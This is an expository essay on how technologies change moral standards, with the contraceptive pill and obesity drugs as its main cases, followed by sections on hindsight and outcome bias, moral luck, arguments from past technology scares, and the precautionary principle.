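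A woman who regularly has sex without contraception has about an 85% chance of becoming pregnant within a year. The pill cuts this to below 5%, and she can take it without her partner's cooperation. Swierstra points out that moral rules usually need a penalty behind them, and that for unmarried women the penalty for sex had been pregnancy and disgrace, which the pill let them avoid.

The pill cannot fully explain why Dutch sexual morality changed, because condoms had existed since the Middle Ages. Many Dutch people also kept the old morality after the pill arrived, and others had given it up long before. *Understanding value change* (Van de Poel, 2022) reports that people's private values had begun to shift by 1963, although the public norm had not. It also describes what the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri calls pluralistic ignorance, in which people obey a norm they dislike because each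 thinks the others approve of it. If that was common in the Netherlands, the pill may have changed people's values less than it helped them act on values they already held.

Before the pill, Dutch family doctors discouraged contraceptives because unreliable ones led to unwanted pregnancies and so to abortions. The pill was reliable, so the same concern became a reason to prescribe it. Women could also take it for medical reasons, so asking for it did not mean admitting to casual sex. By 1976, 40% of Dutch women were using the pill, and van de Poel doubts that all of them wanted a looser sexual morality.

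Even the contraceptive pill's effect on abortion is unclear. *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, 2022) lists fewer abortions among the pill's effects in many countries. Van de Poel's own paper cites the same Dutch article to show that the abortion rate hardly changed, because accidental pregnancies became less acceptable as they became rarer.

American economists have tried to measure the pill's influence by comparing states that gave young unmarried women access to it at different times. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz concluded in 2002 that access led women to marry later and helped more of them enter professions such as law and medicine. Caitlin Myers re-examined the state laws in 2017 and found that access to the pill had little effect on early marriage and motherhood, while legal abortion had a large one. These studies measure what women did, which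 is only indirect evidence of what anyone thought was right. The pill probably sped up a change that had already begun, but nobody knows how far the change would have gone without the pill.

The pill's effect also depended on the values people already held. Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink (2009), in *Exploring Techno-Moral Change*, argue that the pill helped women in the West claim sexual autonomy because autonomy was already a recognised value there. In a patriarchal society, the pill could make it harder for a wife to refuse sex with her husband, since she could no longer point to the risk of pregnancy.

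### Six mechanisms

In 2023 the philosophers John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra sorted the ways in which technology changes moral beliefs and practices into six mechanisms.

| What the technology changes | Example | Moral effect |
|---|---|---|
| The options people have | A ventilator keeps a body working after the brain has stopped | Doctors must decide whether they may do this to preserve organs for donation |
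| The cost of an action | People can insult strangers online without giving their names | The norm of politeness weakens |
| Who can have a relationship with whom | People get to know others on distant continents | They may extend their moral concern to them |
| What people in a relationship expect of each other | Work email reaches employees at home | Employees feel a duty to reply, and some countries restrict such messages |
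| The balance of power | Car buyers compare prices online | Salespeople bargain more honestly |
| How people perceive a situation | Ultrasound shows parents an image of the foetus | Some see a child who needs protection, others a patient about whom they must make a choice |

One technology can change standards in several of these ways at once. The pill made sex less likely to lead to pregnancy, gave women more power over whether to have children, and led other people to hold them responsible for accidental pregnancies. A technology can also change norms that have little to do with its purpose, as when the pill helped to reduce the stigma of having children outside marriage. The economist Marina Adshade argues that as sex outside marriage became acceptable, more people had it without contraception or with contraception that failed. More children were born to unmarried mothers, and the stigma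 faded as this became common.

Danaher and Sætra try to explain how beliefs change but leave open whether the new beliefs are better. An ultrasound image may give parents knowledge they lacked, or it may mislead them by making a foetus look more independent of its mother than it is.

### Not knowing which standard applies

Swierstra describes most morality as routine, which people rarely notice until something disturbs it. A new technology makes some routines unworkable, people argue about what to do, and a new routine may settle in. Nickel and colleagues reply that routines can also change quietly, as when someone moves to a city and picks up its habits. A technology can also cause an uproar before anyone has used it. They think the disruptive cases involve *moral uncertainty*, in which people do not know which values apply or how to apply them. Software that cheated on emissions tests caused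 outrage but no moral uncertainty, because hardly anyone doubted that it was wrong.

The home pregnancy test, which reached shops in the late 1970s, let a woman learn that she was pregnant before anyone else did, and decide what to do and whom to tell. Some doctors and laboratory staff doubted that women could use the test correctly. In 1976 one practitioner wrote to the *American Journal of Public Health* to ask for laws limiting "such potentially dangerous kits". Advice books and magazines linked the tests with promiscuity, and many women travelled to another town to buy one so that they wouldn't be recognised in the shop.

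From the early 1950s, ventilators kept hearts beating in patients whose brains showed no activity. The neurologist C. Miller Fisher said of such patients in 1955 that "we had no language to describe them". Anaesthetists asked Pope Pius XII about them in 1957, and he answered that doctors would have to define death. One American newspaper took his statement to mean that doctors could do everything possible to keep such patients alive, and another that they could switch off the ventilator. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed criteria for *brain death*, which soon became widely accepted. Surgeons were by then transplanting kidneys and hearts, and some committee members wanted criteria that would not obstruct transplants.

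The rule that surgeons may take vital organs only from the dead never changed, but the new definition of "dead" included people whose hearts were still beating. Whether these transplants were acceptable by the earlier standard therefore depends on which meaning of "dead" we use. In 1955, there was no settled standard for judging whether it was good to keep such patients on a ventilator.

Nickel and colleagues' third case is the contraceptive pill. All three cases come from medicine, and the researchers chose them partly because good records existed. They suspect that social media work differently, by dividing people into groups that no longer try to settle moral questions together.

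### The four combinations

Call the standards that people hold when they decide about a technology the *earlier standards*, and those they will hold if they adopt it the *later standards*. Each can be used to compare the world with the technology and the world without it, which gives four combinations:

| | Good by later standards | Bad by later standards |
|---|---|---|
| Good by earlier standards | The washing machine, which saved women drudgery and later made it easier for them to take a job | Steam pumps that drained marshes for farming, once people had come to value wetlands |
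| Bad by earlier standards | The pill, by the dominant Dutch morality of 1960 and that of 1980 | Software that cheats on emissions tests |

Some of these examples are debatable. Sceptics argue that washing machines mainly led people to expect cleaner clothes, so that women did as much washing as before. The pumps changed people's standards only indirectly, by making marshes rare.

Judgments by earlier and later standards can also differ when people's basic values haven't changed. Suppose someone in 1960 objected to sex before marriage only because it produced children whom nobody could support. That person could accept it once the pill was available and still care as much about the children. Someone who valued chastity for its own sake would have to change their mind about what matters to accept it. Van de Poel sees no obvious factor in this case that would justify a change in what is morally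 acceptable. This seems too strong, because the pill had reduced the risk of pregnancy, and for some people that risk was the whole objection.

### Which standards to use

Most people judge a new technology by present standards. Swierstra notes that both sides in disputes about new technology do this, with promoters promising to serve existing values and opponents warning of a threat to them. The people deciding can then defend their verdict with reasons they accept. But they also assume that they have little left to learn about morality, and few generations have been right to assume that. Present standards can also conflict. Swierstra describes morality as a field of competing forces, and a Dutch official in 1960 could have found supporters of sexual freedom as well as of chastity.

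Using later standards has the opposite fault. Promoters of technology sometimes argue that people were shocked at first by vaccination, trains and test-tube babies, and then got used to them. But if it were enough that people will come to approve, any technology that was good at changing minds would pass. The rule can also approve opposite decisions. Take a technology with the following invented scores:

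| Standards | World with the technology | World without it |
|---|---|---|
| Held now | 4 | 6 |
| Held later, if people adopt it | 8 | 3 |
| Held later, if people reject it | 4 | 6 |

If people adopt the technology, they will later rate adoption 8 and rejection 3. If they reject it, they will later rate rejection 6 and adoption 4. Either way, they will think they chose correctly. Choosing adoption because 8 is higher than 6 assumes that both groups use the same scale. This comparison would also favour a technology that merely made people easy to please.

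An official could also accept only verdicts on which the two sets of standards agree, as with conflicting measures of benefit. Under this rule, the official would reject the cheating software but reach no verdict on the pill or the pumps, the cases that made a rule necessary. Even when the standards agree, both may be wrong. The cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seeds, appeared in the United States in 1793 and made slavery far more profitable. White planters welcomed it at the time, and by the 1830s, when politicians such as John C. Calhoun were calling slavery "a positive good", the planters' own standards gave them even less reason to object.

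The remaining option is to judge the technology by the standards people would still hold after reflection. Van de Poel discusses several versions, including what people would want if they were fully informed, and what they want to want. A smoker may crave a cigarette and wish the craving would go away, so the wish is the better guide to what the smoker values. But people can have wicked wishes about their own desires, and specifying the ideal conditions for reflection requires a value judgement.

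Van de Poel finds it more promising to treat values as beliefs about what is good, which people can be justified in changing when they gain new information or experience. A change in values may then be an improvement, a decline or morally neutral, or people may not know enough to tell. This is the best of the four answers because it makes the verdict depend on people's reasons for their views rather than on when they held them. But people often lack the relevant experience until they use the technology, so an official can do only part of the reflection in advance, for example by asking which current norms rest on facts that the technology will change.

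### Approval and habituation

The philosopher Jon Elster studied a similar problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title comes from the fable in which a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster calls this an *adaptive preference*, meaning a person stops wanting something because it is out of reach, without noticing why. He distinguishes this from deliberately learning to be content with little. One of his examples is the Industrial Revolution. If villagers were content only because they could not imagine leaving, their contentment is weak evidence that village life was better.

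Adaptation can also favour a new technology. People who can no longer bank or travel without a smartphone may come to like having one, partly because they would be miserable if they kept wishing for the old arrangements.

Elster suggests a way to tell habituation from learning. Suppose a villager moves to a city and comes to prefer it. If she moves back and soon prefers the village again, her preferences were following her circumstances. If she still prefers the city, she has probably learned something. The test is imperfect, because an addict may go on wanting a drug long after giving it up. It is also hard to apply to a whole society, which can rarely go back, but small versions are possible. People who gave up Facebook for four weeks in the 2018 experiment valued it less afterwards, which suggests habit accounted for part of their earlier valuation.

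By this test, women who lived as adults both before and after the pill are better witnesses than those who knew only one period. Such witnesses become scarce as time passes. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart held that people form their values mainly before adulthood, so a society's values change largely because the young replace the old. If he is right, much of the later approval comes from people who never compared the two periods. Why people changed their minds also matters. The Dutch doctors who began to prescribe the pill had a reason they would have accepted before it existed, so they were not merely getting used to it.

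The philosopher L. A. Paul asks in *Transformative Experience* (2014) how anyone can rationally choose something that will change them. She imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire. All her friends have accepted, and they say that they love it and that no human can understand what it is like. Their enthusiasm is hard to interpret because becoming vampires also changed what they care about. Paul thinks having a first child is a real example. Would-be parents cannot know what it will be like for them, and it may change their preferences, so they cannot calculate its expected value in the usual way. She suggests they instead ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

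One objection is that people can rely on statistics about how satisfied parents are. Paul replies that someone who does this has stopped deciding from their own point of view. That matters less for a ministry, which has to rely on evidence about other people anyway, but the ministry still has to interpret the approval of people whom the technology has changed. Paul's solution, that a woman may have a child partly to find out who she will become, does not help the ministry, because a wish to see what a nation would turn into is a poor reason to change the lives of millions of people who don't share it.

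### The obesity pill

Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink proposed *techno-moral scenarios*, stories in which a technology and people's morality change each other, as a way to think about later standards before the technology arrives. They want these stories to help people discuss a technology as part of the society it may help to create, and notice that their own standards could change. They do not offer the stories as predictions, because they consider predicting the future impossible.

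The method relies on the tendency of disputes about new technologies to repeat the same arguments, such as that progress cannot be stopped or that people should not interfere with nature. The three set out the procedure in a 2010 paper. Scenario writers first describe current moral views and practices around the problem. They then introduce the technology and use the stock arguments to work out what people would say for and against it, including how each side would reply to the other. Finally, they judge how the dispute might plausibly be settled, and the result can start another round. The three had illustrated the method in 2009 with fragments of a scenario about a future pill against obesity. In *Retooling Techno-Moral Scenarios*, Arnaldi later revised the method to cover how institutions assign responsibility.

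*Obesity in 2020* (Swierstra and Keulartz, 2011) returns to obesity with three full scenarios about the effects of genetic research. There is no cure in the first two. In one, genetic tests lead people to treat body weight as a personal duty, and in the other, lawsuits and research shift the blame to food companies, schools and employers. In the third, researchers develop a drug for a small group of patients with a genetic disorder, and it soon spreads over the internet as a lifestyle product. People come to see obesity as a disease rather than a sin. It also becomes a sign of low income, because the poor cannot afford the drug. Some conservatives insist that only "natural" weight control is authentic, while critics on the left call the drug a "technological fix" that leaves the social causes of obesity in place.

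American regulators approved the first GLP-1 drug for obesity in 2014. These drugs imitate GLP-1, a hormone that makes people feel full. They became famous with semaglutide, which is sold as Ozempic for diabetes and as Wegovy for weight loss. *The societal implications of using glucagon like peptide 1 receptor agonists* (2025) describes rapid growth in the number of such drugs, including orforglipron, a tablet that had good results in late-stage trials.

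Several of the arguments in the third scenario have since appeared. Räsänen and Ahola-Launonen (2025), in *Weighty matters*, argue that treating drugs as the solution to a socially produced problem makes structural remedies seem less urgent, which is close to the "technological fix" objection. The complaint about authenticity has turned out to extend beyond a few conservatives. In an experiment published in December 2025, participants gave the most praise for weight lost through diet and exercise alone, less when the person had also taken Ozempic, and least when the description mentioned only the drug. They were also less inclined to think an Ozempic user had really changed as a person.

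The shift from seeing obesity as a sin to seeing it as a disease is far from complete. The *New Yorker* writer Jia Tolentino complains, according to an essay in Law & Liberty, that the new drugs have not led people to see appetites as biological facts. Other critics reject the medical approach itself. Chastain, Meadows and Adams (2026) call the drugs "a triumph of marketing over patient care" in *GLP-1 medications for weight-loss*. Cost and gaps in insurance limit who gets the drugs, as Swierstra and Keulartz expected, but it is too early to say whether obesity will become a mark of poverty.

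The largest error in the scenario, called "The Liberation of Fun" because its users embrace pleasure without guilt, was about how the drug would work. The imagined drug changed the metabolism so that people could eat as they liked without gaining weight, while the real drugs reduce the desire to eat. Because of this error, the scenario hardly touches on a moral question the real drugs have raised, which is whether people are responsible for appetites that an injection can turn down. In the scenario, the drug also came from work on a rare genetic disorder, but the real drugs came from research on diabetes.

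It is hard to say how much credit the method deserves for the arguments it got right. Some were already familiar from disputes about Prozac and Ritalin, which the scenario mentions, so a well-read critic might have predicted them without it. Two of the three scenarios contained no effective drug, and describing several futures makes it more likely that one will look right. But Swierstra and Keulartz were not trying to predict, and an official who had read all three scenarios in 2011 would at least have known that attitudes to obesity could move in opposite directions.

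A fairer test is whether scenarios improve people's thinking at the time. *Ethical foresight in action*, from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, describes a small pilot with two groups. One discussed a short factual scenario set at a single date, while the other received the same information within a detailed timeline that raised ethical issues. After 90 minutes, the organisers judged that the first group's discussion often lacked depth and that its policy recommendations lacked nuance. But they knew which group was which, and the second group may have done better simply because it had a richer story to discuss.

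## How knowing the outcome distorts the judgement

Anyone who now reads the three obesity scenarios of 2011 knows that effective drugs have since arrived. The third scenario therefore looks like the obvious forecast, and it is hard to tell how likely it seemed at the time. This is *hindsight bias*, the tendency to see an outcome, once known, as more foreseeable than it was. *Outcome bias* is the related error of rating a decision better or worse because of how it turned out. Someone with hindsight bias thinks that the chemists of 1930 should have expected CFCs to damage the ozone layer. A person who accepts that nobody could have expected the damage may still show outcome bias by thinking less of the decision because of it.

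Both errors affect judgements about new technologies, because people learn what to fear and whom to trust largely from old cases whose outcomes they know.

### Fischhoff's three experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). In his first experiment, 367 students each read one or two short passages about unfamiliar events: a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two cases of psychotherapy. Some students read only the passage, while others also read a sentence reporting one of four possible outcomes as the true one. Different groups read different outcomes, so most of these reports were false. All the students then estimated the probability of each of the four outcomes.

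One group's answers about the war show the effect:

| Outcome | Probability from students who read no outcome | Probability from students who read that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

All 24 comparisons of this kind differed in the same direction, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The endings also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who had read that the British won rated the relevance of this fact at an average of 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who had read that the Gurkhas won rated it at 4.11.

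These students may have been learning from the outcome, since a Gurkha victory is evidence of how strong the Gurkhas were. Fischhoff imagines a judge who knows of four identical wars, two of which the Gurkhas won. If they win a fifth, the judge can reasonably put their chances above 50%.

His other two experiments rule this explanation out, because he asked what people would say without knowing the outcome and could check their answers. In the second, 80 students read about all four events, each with an ending, and answered as if they did not know what had happened. On average they gave the reported outcome 9.2 points more than students who really did not know. In the third, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who had read an ending gave that outcome 8.7 points more than those who had not. Asking people to ignore the outcome therefore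 made little difference.

Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth found a similar effect in people's memory of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, participants estimated the chances of events such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Weeks or months later, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

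### Later tests of hindsight bias

*Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a random person who knows the outcome will give it a higher probability than a random person who does not about two times in three, compared with one time in two if there were no bias.

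Two later replications failed. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who did not. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, also lists a failed replication by Pinto (2024). The two failures may not be independent, because both studies added questions about depression and report their main result in almost the same words.

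The Brazilian result is better evidence against a large bias than against a small one. If Seda and colleagues divided their sample into five equal groups, as in Fischhoff's design, each group had about 86 people. A comparison of two such groups would almost always detect an effect of 0.60, but would detect one of 0.20 only about a quarter of the time. When they combined all their comparisons, they found an effect of 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.37. An estimate should normally lie near the middle of its interval, so one of these figures may be a misprint. If the interval is right, it excludes both zero and the 0.60 that Chen and colleagues found.

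Reviews of many studies also point to a modest effect. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17, or about 0.35 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) found an average of 0.39 standard deviations across 95 studies. Only 12 of those 95 were unpublished, so the true average may be lower if researchers tended not to publish studies that failed to find the bias. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (Fischhoff, 2025) reports that later studies found the bias in many different settings. But Fischhoff describes studies he especially likes, so his review is a poor guide to how often researchers fail to find it. Hindsight bias is probably real, but it is often small and varies with the task.

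Hindsight bias also has several parts, which do not always occur together. Roese and Vohs (2012) distinguish misremembering one's own forecast, thinking that the outcome was inevitable, and thinking that one could have foreseen it. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' memories of what they had expected moved towards the outcome, yet they rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had before they knew it.

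Roese and Vohs suggest that people who feel they controlled a failure tend to say they could never have seen it coming, while bystanders tend to say they knew it would happen. If so, a manufacturer and its critics will disagree about whether a harm was foreseeable even when they have read the same documents, and neither side's recollection is a reliable guide.

### Rating a decision by its result

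In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that stopped him from working. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it killed 8% of patients. His doctor decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when told the operation succeeded and −0.05 when told the man died. Across all the pairs of success and failure versions, the average rating was 0.70 higher for success.

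Baron and Hershey told students to rate the quality of the thinking and gave them all the probabilities that the doctor had. They asked the last eight participants whether outcomes should count, and seven said no. Those seven still gave higher ratings to decisions that had turned out well.

Some students may have suspected that a real doctor would know more about the patient than they did. Another experiment ruled this out by using gambles on a fair roulette wheel. One man could have $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. His reasons for each choice were the same wherever the wheel stopped, but students rated him higher when his choice turned out better. On a scale from −30 to 30, they gave him 7.5 if he gambled and won, and −6.5 if he gambled and lost. If he took the $200, they gave him 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won.

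*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the medical experiment with 692 people and found effects of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. The different design probably explains part of the increase. Baron and Hershey's students saw both versions of each case, and many remembered and repeated their first answer. In the replication, different people rated the successes and the failures. Even participants who said that outcomes should not count showed an effect of 0.64. The evidence for outcome bias is therefore stronger than the evidence for hindsight bias, at least for short descriptions of medical decisions.

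Baron and Hershey suggest that people learn a useful rule, that bad results often come from bad decisions, and then apply it where it does not hold. An outcome may also draw attention to some arguments and away from others. When a patient dies in surgery, the 8% risk seems more important than the five extra years of life. Baron and Hershey found some evidence of this shift in attention, but not enough to explain the whole effect.

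### When a bad outcome is evidence

The rule is often a good one, because outsiders rarely know everything that the people deciding knew. Suppose that 20% of careful assessments of new technologies end badly, that 40% of careless ones do, and that half of all assessments are careful. Of 200 assessments, 20 careful ones and 40 careless ones will then end badly. Someone who knows only that an assessment ended badly should lower their estimate of the chance that it was careful from a half to one third (20 in 60), and is biased only if they lower it further.

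The outcome should count for less as the judge learns more about how the assessment was done:

| What the judge has seen | Chance that the assessment was careful, before the outcome | After a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 33% |
| A favourable summary | 80% | 67% |
| Most of the file | 95% | 90% |
| Everything the assessors knew and did | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, no change is justified. The students who rated the gambler were in this position because they knew the odds as well as he did. An official who reads a complete record of a careful drug trial is in nearly the same position.

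A bad outcome can be evidence about the drug. If a drug expected to kill 8% of patients kills the first five who take it, doctors should raise that estimate before treating a sixth. But the deaths do not show that the first doctor reasoned badly from the estimate available at the time.

Repeated outcomes are much better evidence than single ones. If one team's assessments end badly three times in a row, and the results are independent, the chance that the team is careful falls from 50% to 11%. But inquiries usually examine a single disaster. Baron and Hershey note that governments seldom set up commissions to investigate decisions that turned out well. In the example above, inquiries into every failure would examine 40 careless assessments and miss the other 60, which were just as careless but happened to end well. An agency that wants to find careless assessors would do better to examine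 a random sample of decisions.

Roese and Vohs warn that employees may also become wary of anything new if managers blame them for harms that nobody could have foreseen. An official who rejects a useful drug is less likely to be blamed than one who approves a drug that turns out to be harmful, because the patients the rejected drug would have saved are hard to identify.

### Moral luck

Some philosophers think that outcomes matter to blame itself, and not only as evidence of what people knew or how carefully they acted. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel called this *moral luck* in a pair of papers from 1976. Nagel imagines a drunk driver whose car swerves onto the pavement. The driver is to blame for a death if someone is there, but only for reckless driving if nobody is, although the driving is equally bad in both cases. Nagel thought that people believe both that blame should depend only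 on what a person controls and that the driver who kills is more to blame. He thought that these beliefs contradict each other and that neither is easy to give up.

Williams's main example is closer to the position of an inventor. He imagines a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family to live and work in the South Seas. Williams argues that only success could justify the choice, and the painter cannot know beforehand whether he will succeed. If an injury stops him from painting, he never learns whether he was right to go, but if he paints and the work is bad, the project itself has failed. Similarly, a laboratory fire does not show that an invention was a mistake, but the poisoning of its users does.

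Those who reject moral luck reply that outcomes affect how people feel and what others can prove, but not how much blame anyone deserves. Suppose two firms run the same tests on two food additives, get the same reassuring results and start selling. Ten years later, one additive turns out to cause cancer. On this view, the two firms' conduct deserves the same judgement. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman suggests a way to explain why this seems hard to accept. A reckless driver who kills someone is to blame for more things than one who hits nobody, since he is responsible for a death as well as for reckless driving, but the two are equally blameworthy.

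Zimmerman's distinction accounts for most of what people want to say about the two firms. The unlucky firm has something to answer for that the other does not, and it may owe its customers compensation. This can be true even if its tests were just as good. People who don't believe in moral luck can also have practical reasons to punish by results. Baron and Hershey point out that it is usually hard to find out what someone knew, so the severity of the harm can serve as a clue to negligence, and that punishing by results is a simple rule that sets a clear precedent.

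However, moral luck cannot justify the ratings in their experiments, because the students had to rate the thinking behind a decision, not how much blame anyone deserved. Someone who believes in moral luck can think that a doctor whose patient died has more to regret than one whose patient lived, and still agree that both doctors reasoned equally well.

### The argument from past fears

Knowledge of outcomes also shapes a popular argument for new technologies, that people feared earlier ones and the fears proved wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the American libertarian think tank the Cato Institute, Schlott (2026) calls history a helpful guide and concludes that technology makes lives better.

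If people raise the alarm about nearly everything new, an alarm is weak evidence of danger. In the 1890s doctors warned that cycling would give women a permanently strained "bicycle face", and in 1954 the American Senate held hearings on whether comic books turned children into criminals. Before the first "test-tube baby" was born in 1978, critics feared that such children would be abnormal. More than ten million have been born since, and most are healthy. Suppose 10 in 100 new technologies do more harm than good, and people raise the alarm over 9 of those 10 and 72 of the other 90. An alarm then raises the chance that a technology is harmful only from 10% to 11% (9 in 81).

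The conclusion depends on how indiscriminate the alarms are. Suppose scientists issue warnings that describe a specific way the harm could happen, with evidence for it, about half of the harmful technologies but only one in twenty of the harmless ones. Such a warning raises the chance of harm from 10% to 53%. The 1974 warning about CFCs described each chemical step by which they could destroy ozone, so the bicycle scare was no reason to doubt it.

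A fear about a technology can also be correct even if the technology is good overall. People who feared that cars would kill pedestrians were right, and most people still want cars. Testing the argument therefore means checking whether the particular harm happened, not whether the technology improved life.

### Which fears people remember

Selective memory can make past fears look more foolish than they were. People collect and repeat old warnings that came to nothing because they are entertaining. Warnings that proved right tend to become ordinary safety rules, and few people remember who gave them. For example, Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, correctly reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers. Alice Hamilton, an American expert on industrial poisons, was also right when she warned in 1925 against putting lead in petrol.

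Hindsight bias makes the failed warnings look even worse. In 1978 nobody could be sure that babies conceived in a laboratory would be healthy, so some concern was reasonable. Knowing that the babies were healthy makes that outcome seem more predictable than it was, and the critics seem hysterical. Roese and Vohs warn that hindsight bias can also make people overconfident about what comes next, in this case about their ability to spot a silly fear. They cite an experiment on horse-race betting, but Silverstein (2025), in *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence*, knew of no empirical evidence that hindsight bias raises confidence in later decisions.

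Some fears look mistaken in hindsight because people acted on them and prevented the harm. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the American drug regulator, refused to approve thalidomide until the manufacturer supplied better evidence of its safety. The birth defects in countries that had approved it proved her caution right. If every country had refused, there would have been no victims, and her decision might now be seen as needless delay.

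### Technologies missing from the count

People mostly illustrate the argument with technologies that are still around. Those that people feared and then gave up are easily forgotten. Shoe shops used X-ray machines to show customers how well their shoes fitted, until American states began to ban the machines in the 1950s. The American government planned to dig a harbour in Alaska with nuclear explosions, but shelved the plan in 1962 after local people and biologists objected.

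Judging past fears only by the technologies still in use can be misleading. Suppose, for example, that people feared 100 technologies, kept 60 and dropped 40. If 6 of the 60 did more harm than good, the fears were correct for 10% of the technologies still in use. But nobody knows what the other 40 would have done. If all of them would have been harmless, the fears were correct for 6% of the 100, and if all of them would have been harmful, for 46%. Counting the dropped technologies would not necessarily help the pessimists' case, because some of them might have been very useful, and fear would then have done more damage than we can see from the technologies still in use.

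A record of past technologies can never include one that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it. Humanity's survival so far is therefore weaker evidence that technologies are safe than it seems. Close calls are more informative, because people survive to record them.

### Hindsight in written histories

Most people know about old technologies only from accounts by writers who knew how things turned out. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney, who complained that historians make the existing order look inevitable by "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed". A historian of radio, which turned out to be fairly harmless, will quote a worried letter from the 1930s as an example of panic, while a historian of asbestos will quote a very similar letter as an early warning that the authorities ignored.

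Wikipedia is a good place to look for hindsight bias because it keeps every old version of its articles. Comparisons of versions from before and after an event found none in most articles, but found it consistently in those about disasters. After an accident at a power station, for example, editors may add earlier safety warnings that nobody had thought worth including. Even if each addition is true and well sourced, the article can make the accident look more predictable than it was. Readers pick up the bias from such articles, even if they already knew about the disaster and were already biased. *What Determines Hindsight Bias in Written Work?* (Meuer, Nestler and Oeberst, 2023) later examined the causes of the bias in one field study and three experiments.

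When people decide how cautious to be about something new, they most often look to past disasters. If accounts of those disasters exaggerate how clear the warnings were, readers will expect equally clear warnings before the next one, and may take their absence as a sign of safety.

### Remedies

Fischhoff concludes in his 2025 review that telling people about hindsight bias, the simplest remedy, has no discernible effect. Expertise does not reliably protect against the bias either. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among people familiar with the task, but Guilbault and colleagues, who used a stricter definition of expertise, found no difference. Training may help a little. Tangen, Saeri and colleagues reviewed 54 randomised trials of training against cognitive biases in general and found an average improvement of 0.26 standard deviations.

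Roese and Vohs recommend asking people to explain how other outcomes could have happened. In a 1988 experiment by Hal Arkes and colleagues, doctors read about a patient's symptoms, several possible diagnoses and the one that proved correct. Some also had to explain why each diagnosis might have been true. These doctors showed less hindsight bias than the rest, though they still showed some. Roese and Vohs advise stopping at two or three alternatives, because people who try to explain ten find it difficult and may conclude that nothing else could have happened.

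According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, considering any alternative outcome can help as much as considering the opposite one, but there is little evidence on whether the method improves doctors' reasoning in practice. It is also unclear why it works. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* suggests that people may just choose a more moderate answer, somewhere between the possibilities. That would help an inquiry into CFCs, whose harm came as a surprise, but it could lead an inquiry into leaded petrol to understate how foreseeable the danger was.

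Another remedy is to write forecasts down before the outcome is known. Scientists increasingly do this through *preregistration*, publishing their predictions and methods before collecting data. To test whether this helps, Blank, Kieslich and colleagues surveyed 351 researchers who presented posters at conferences (*Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?*, 2026). Rubin reports in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* that there was almost no relation between preregistering a study and how expected its results seemed afterwards (r = −0.01).

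This is a weak test of written forecasts. The researchers chose whether to preregister, and those with the firmest expectations may have been the most likely to do so. The survey also measured how expected the results felt, and a written forecast is useful even if it doesn't change that feeling. Fischhoff and Beyth needed people's original forecasts about Nixon to show that people later misremembered them. If an agency records the probability it gave to each harm, its reasons, and the tests it chose not to run, a later inquiry can read what the officials thought instead of asking them to remember. The inquiry can also see which harms the officials never considered, but the record won't show whether they should have considered them.

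An inquiry can also borrow the design of Fischhoff's experiments by mixing the original file with files on decisions that turned out well, and giving them all to experts who do not know what happened. This would be practical for a little-known medical device but not for CFCs, because any chemist who opened the file would already know that CFCs damage the ozone layer.

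## Whether to permit, restrict or wait when evidence is incomplete

Officials usually have to decide about a technology while experts still disagree about what it will do. Cost-benefit analysis is of limited help then, because it needs probabilities that may be unknown. Lawyers, philosophers and campaigners have therefore proposed simpler rules, most of which set out who has to prove what before a technology goes ahead. Economists ask instead whether it is worth waiting to learn more.

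### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

The precautionary principle grew out of German environmental policy in the 1970s and has been part of European Union law since 1992. It has no agreed wording, and *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) mentions a count of 19 versions. The best known is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It forbids governments to use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage".

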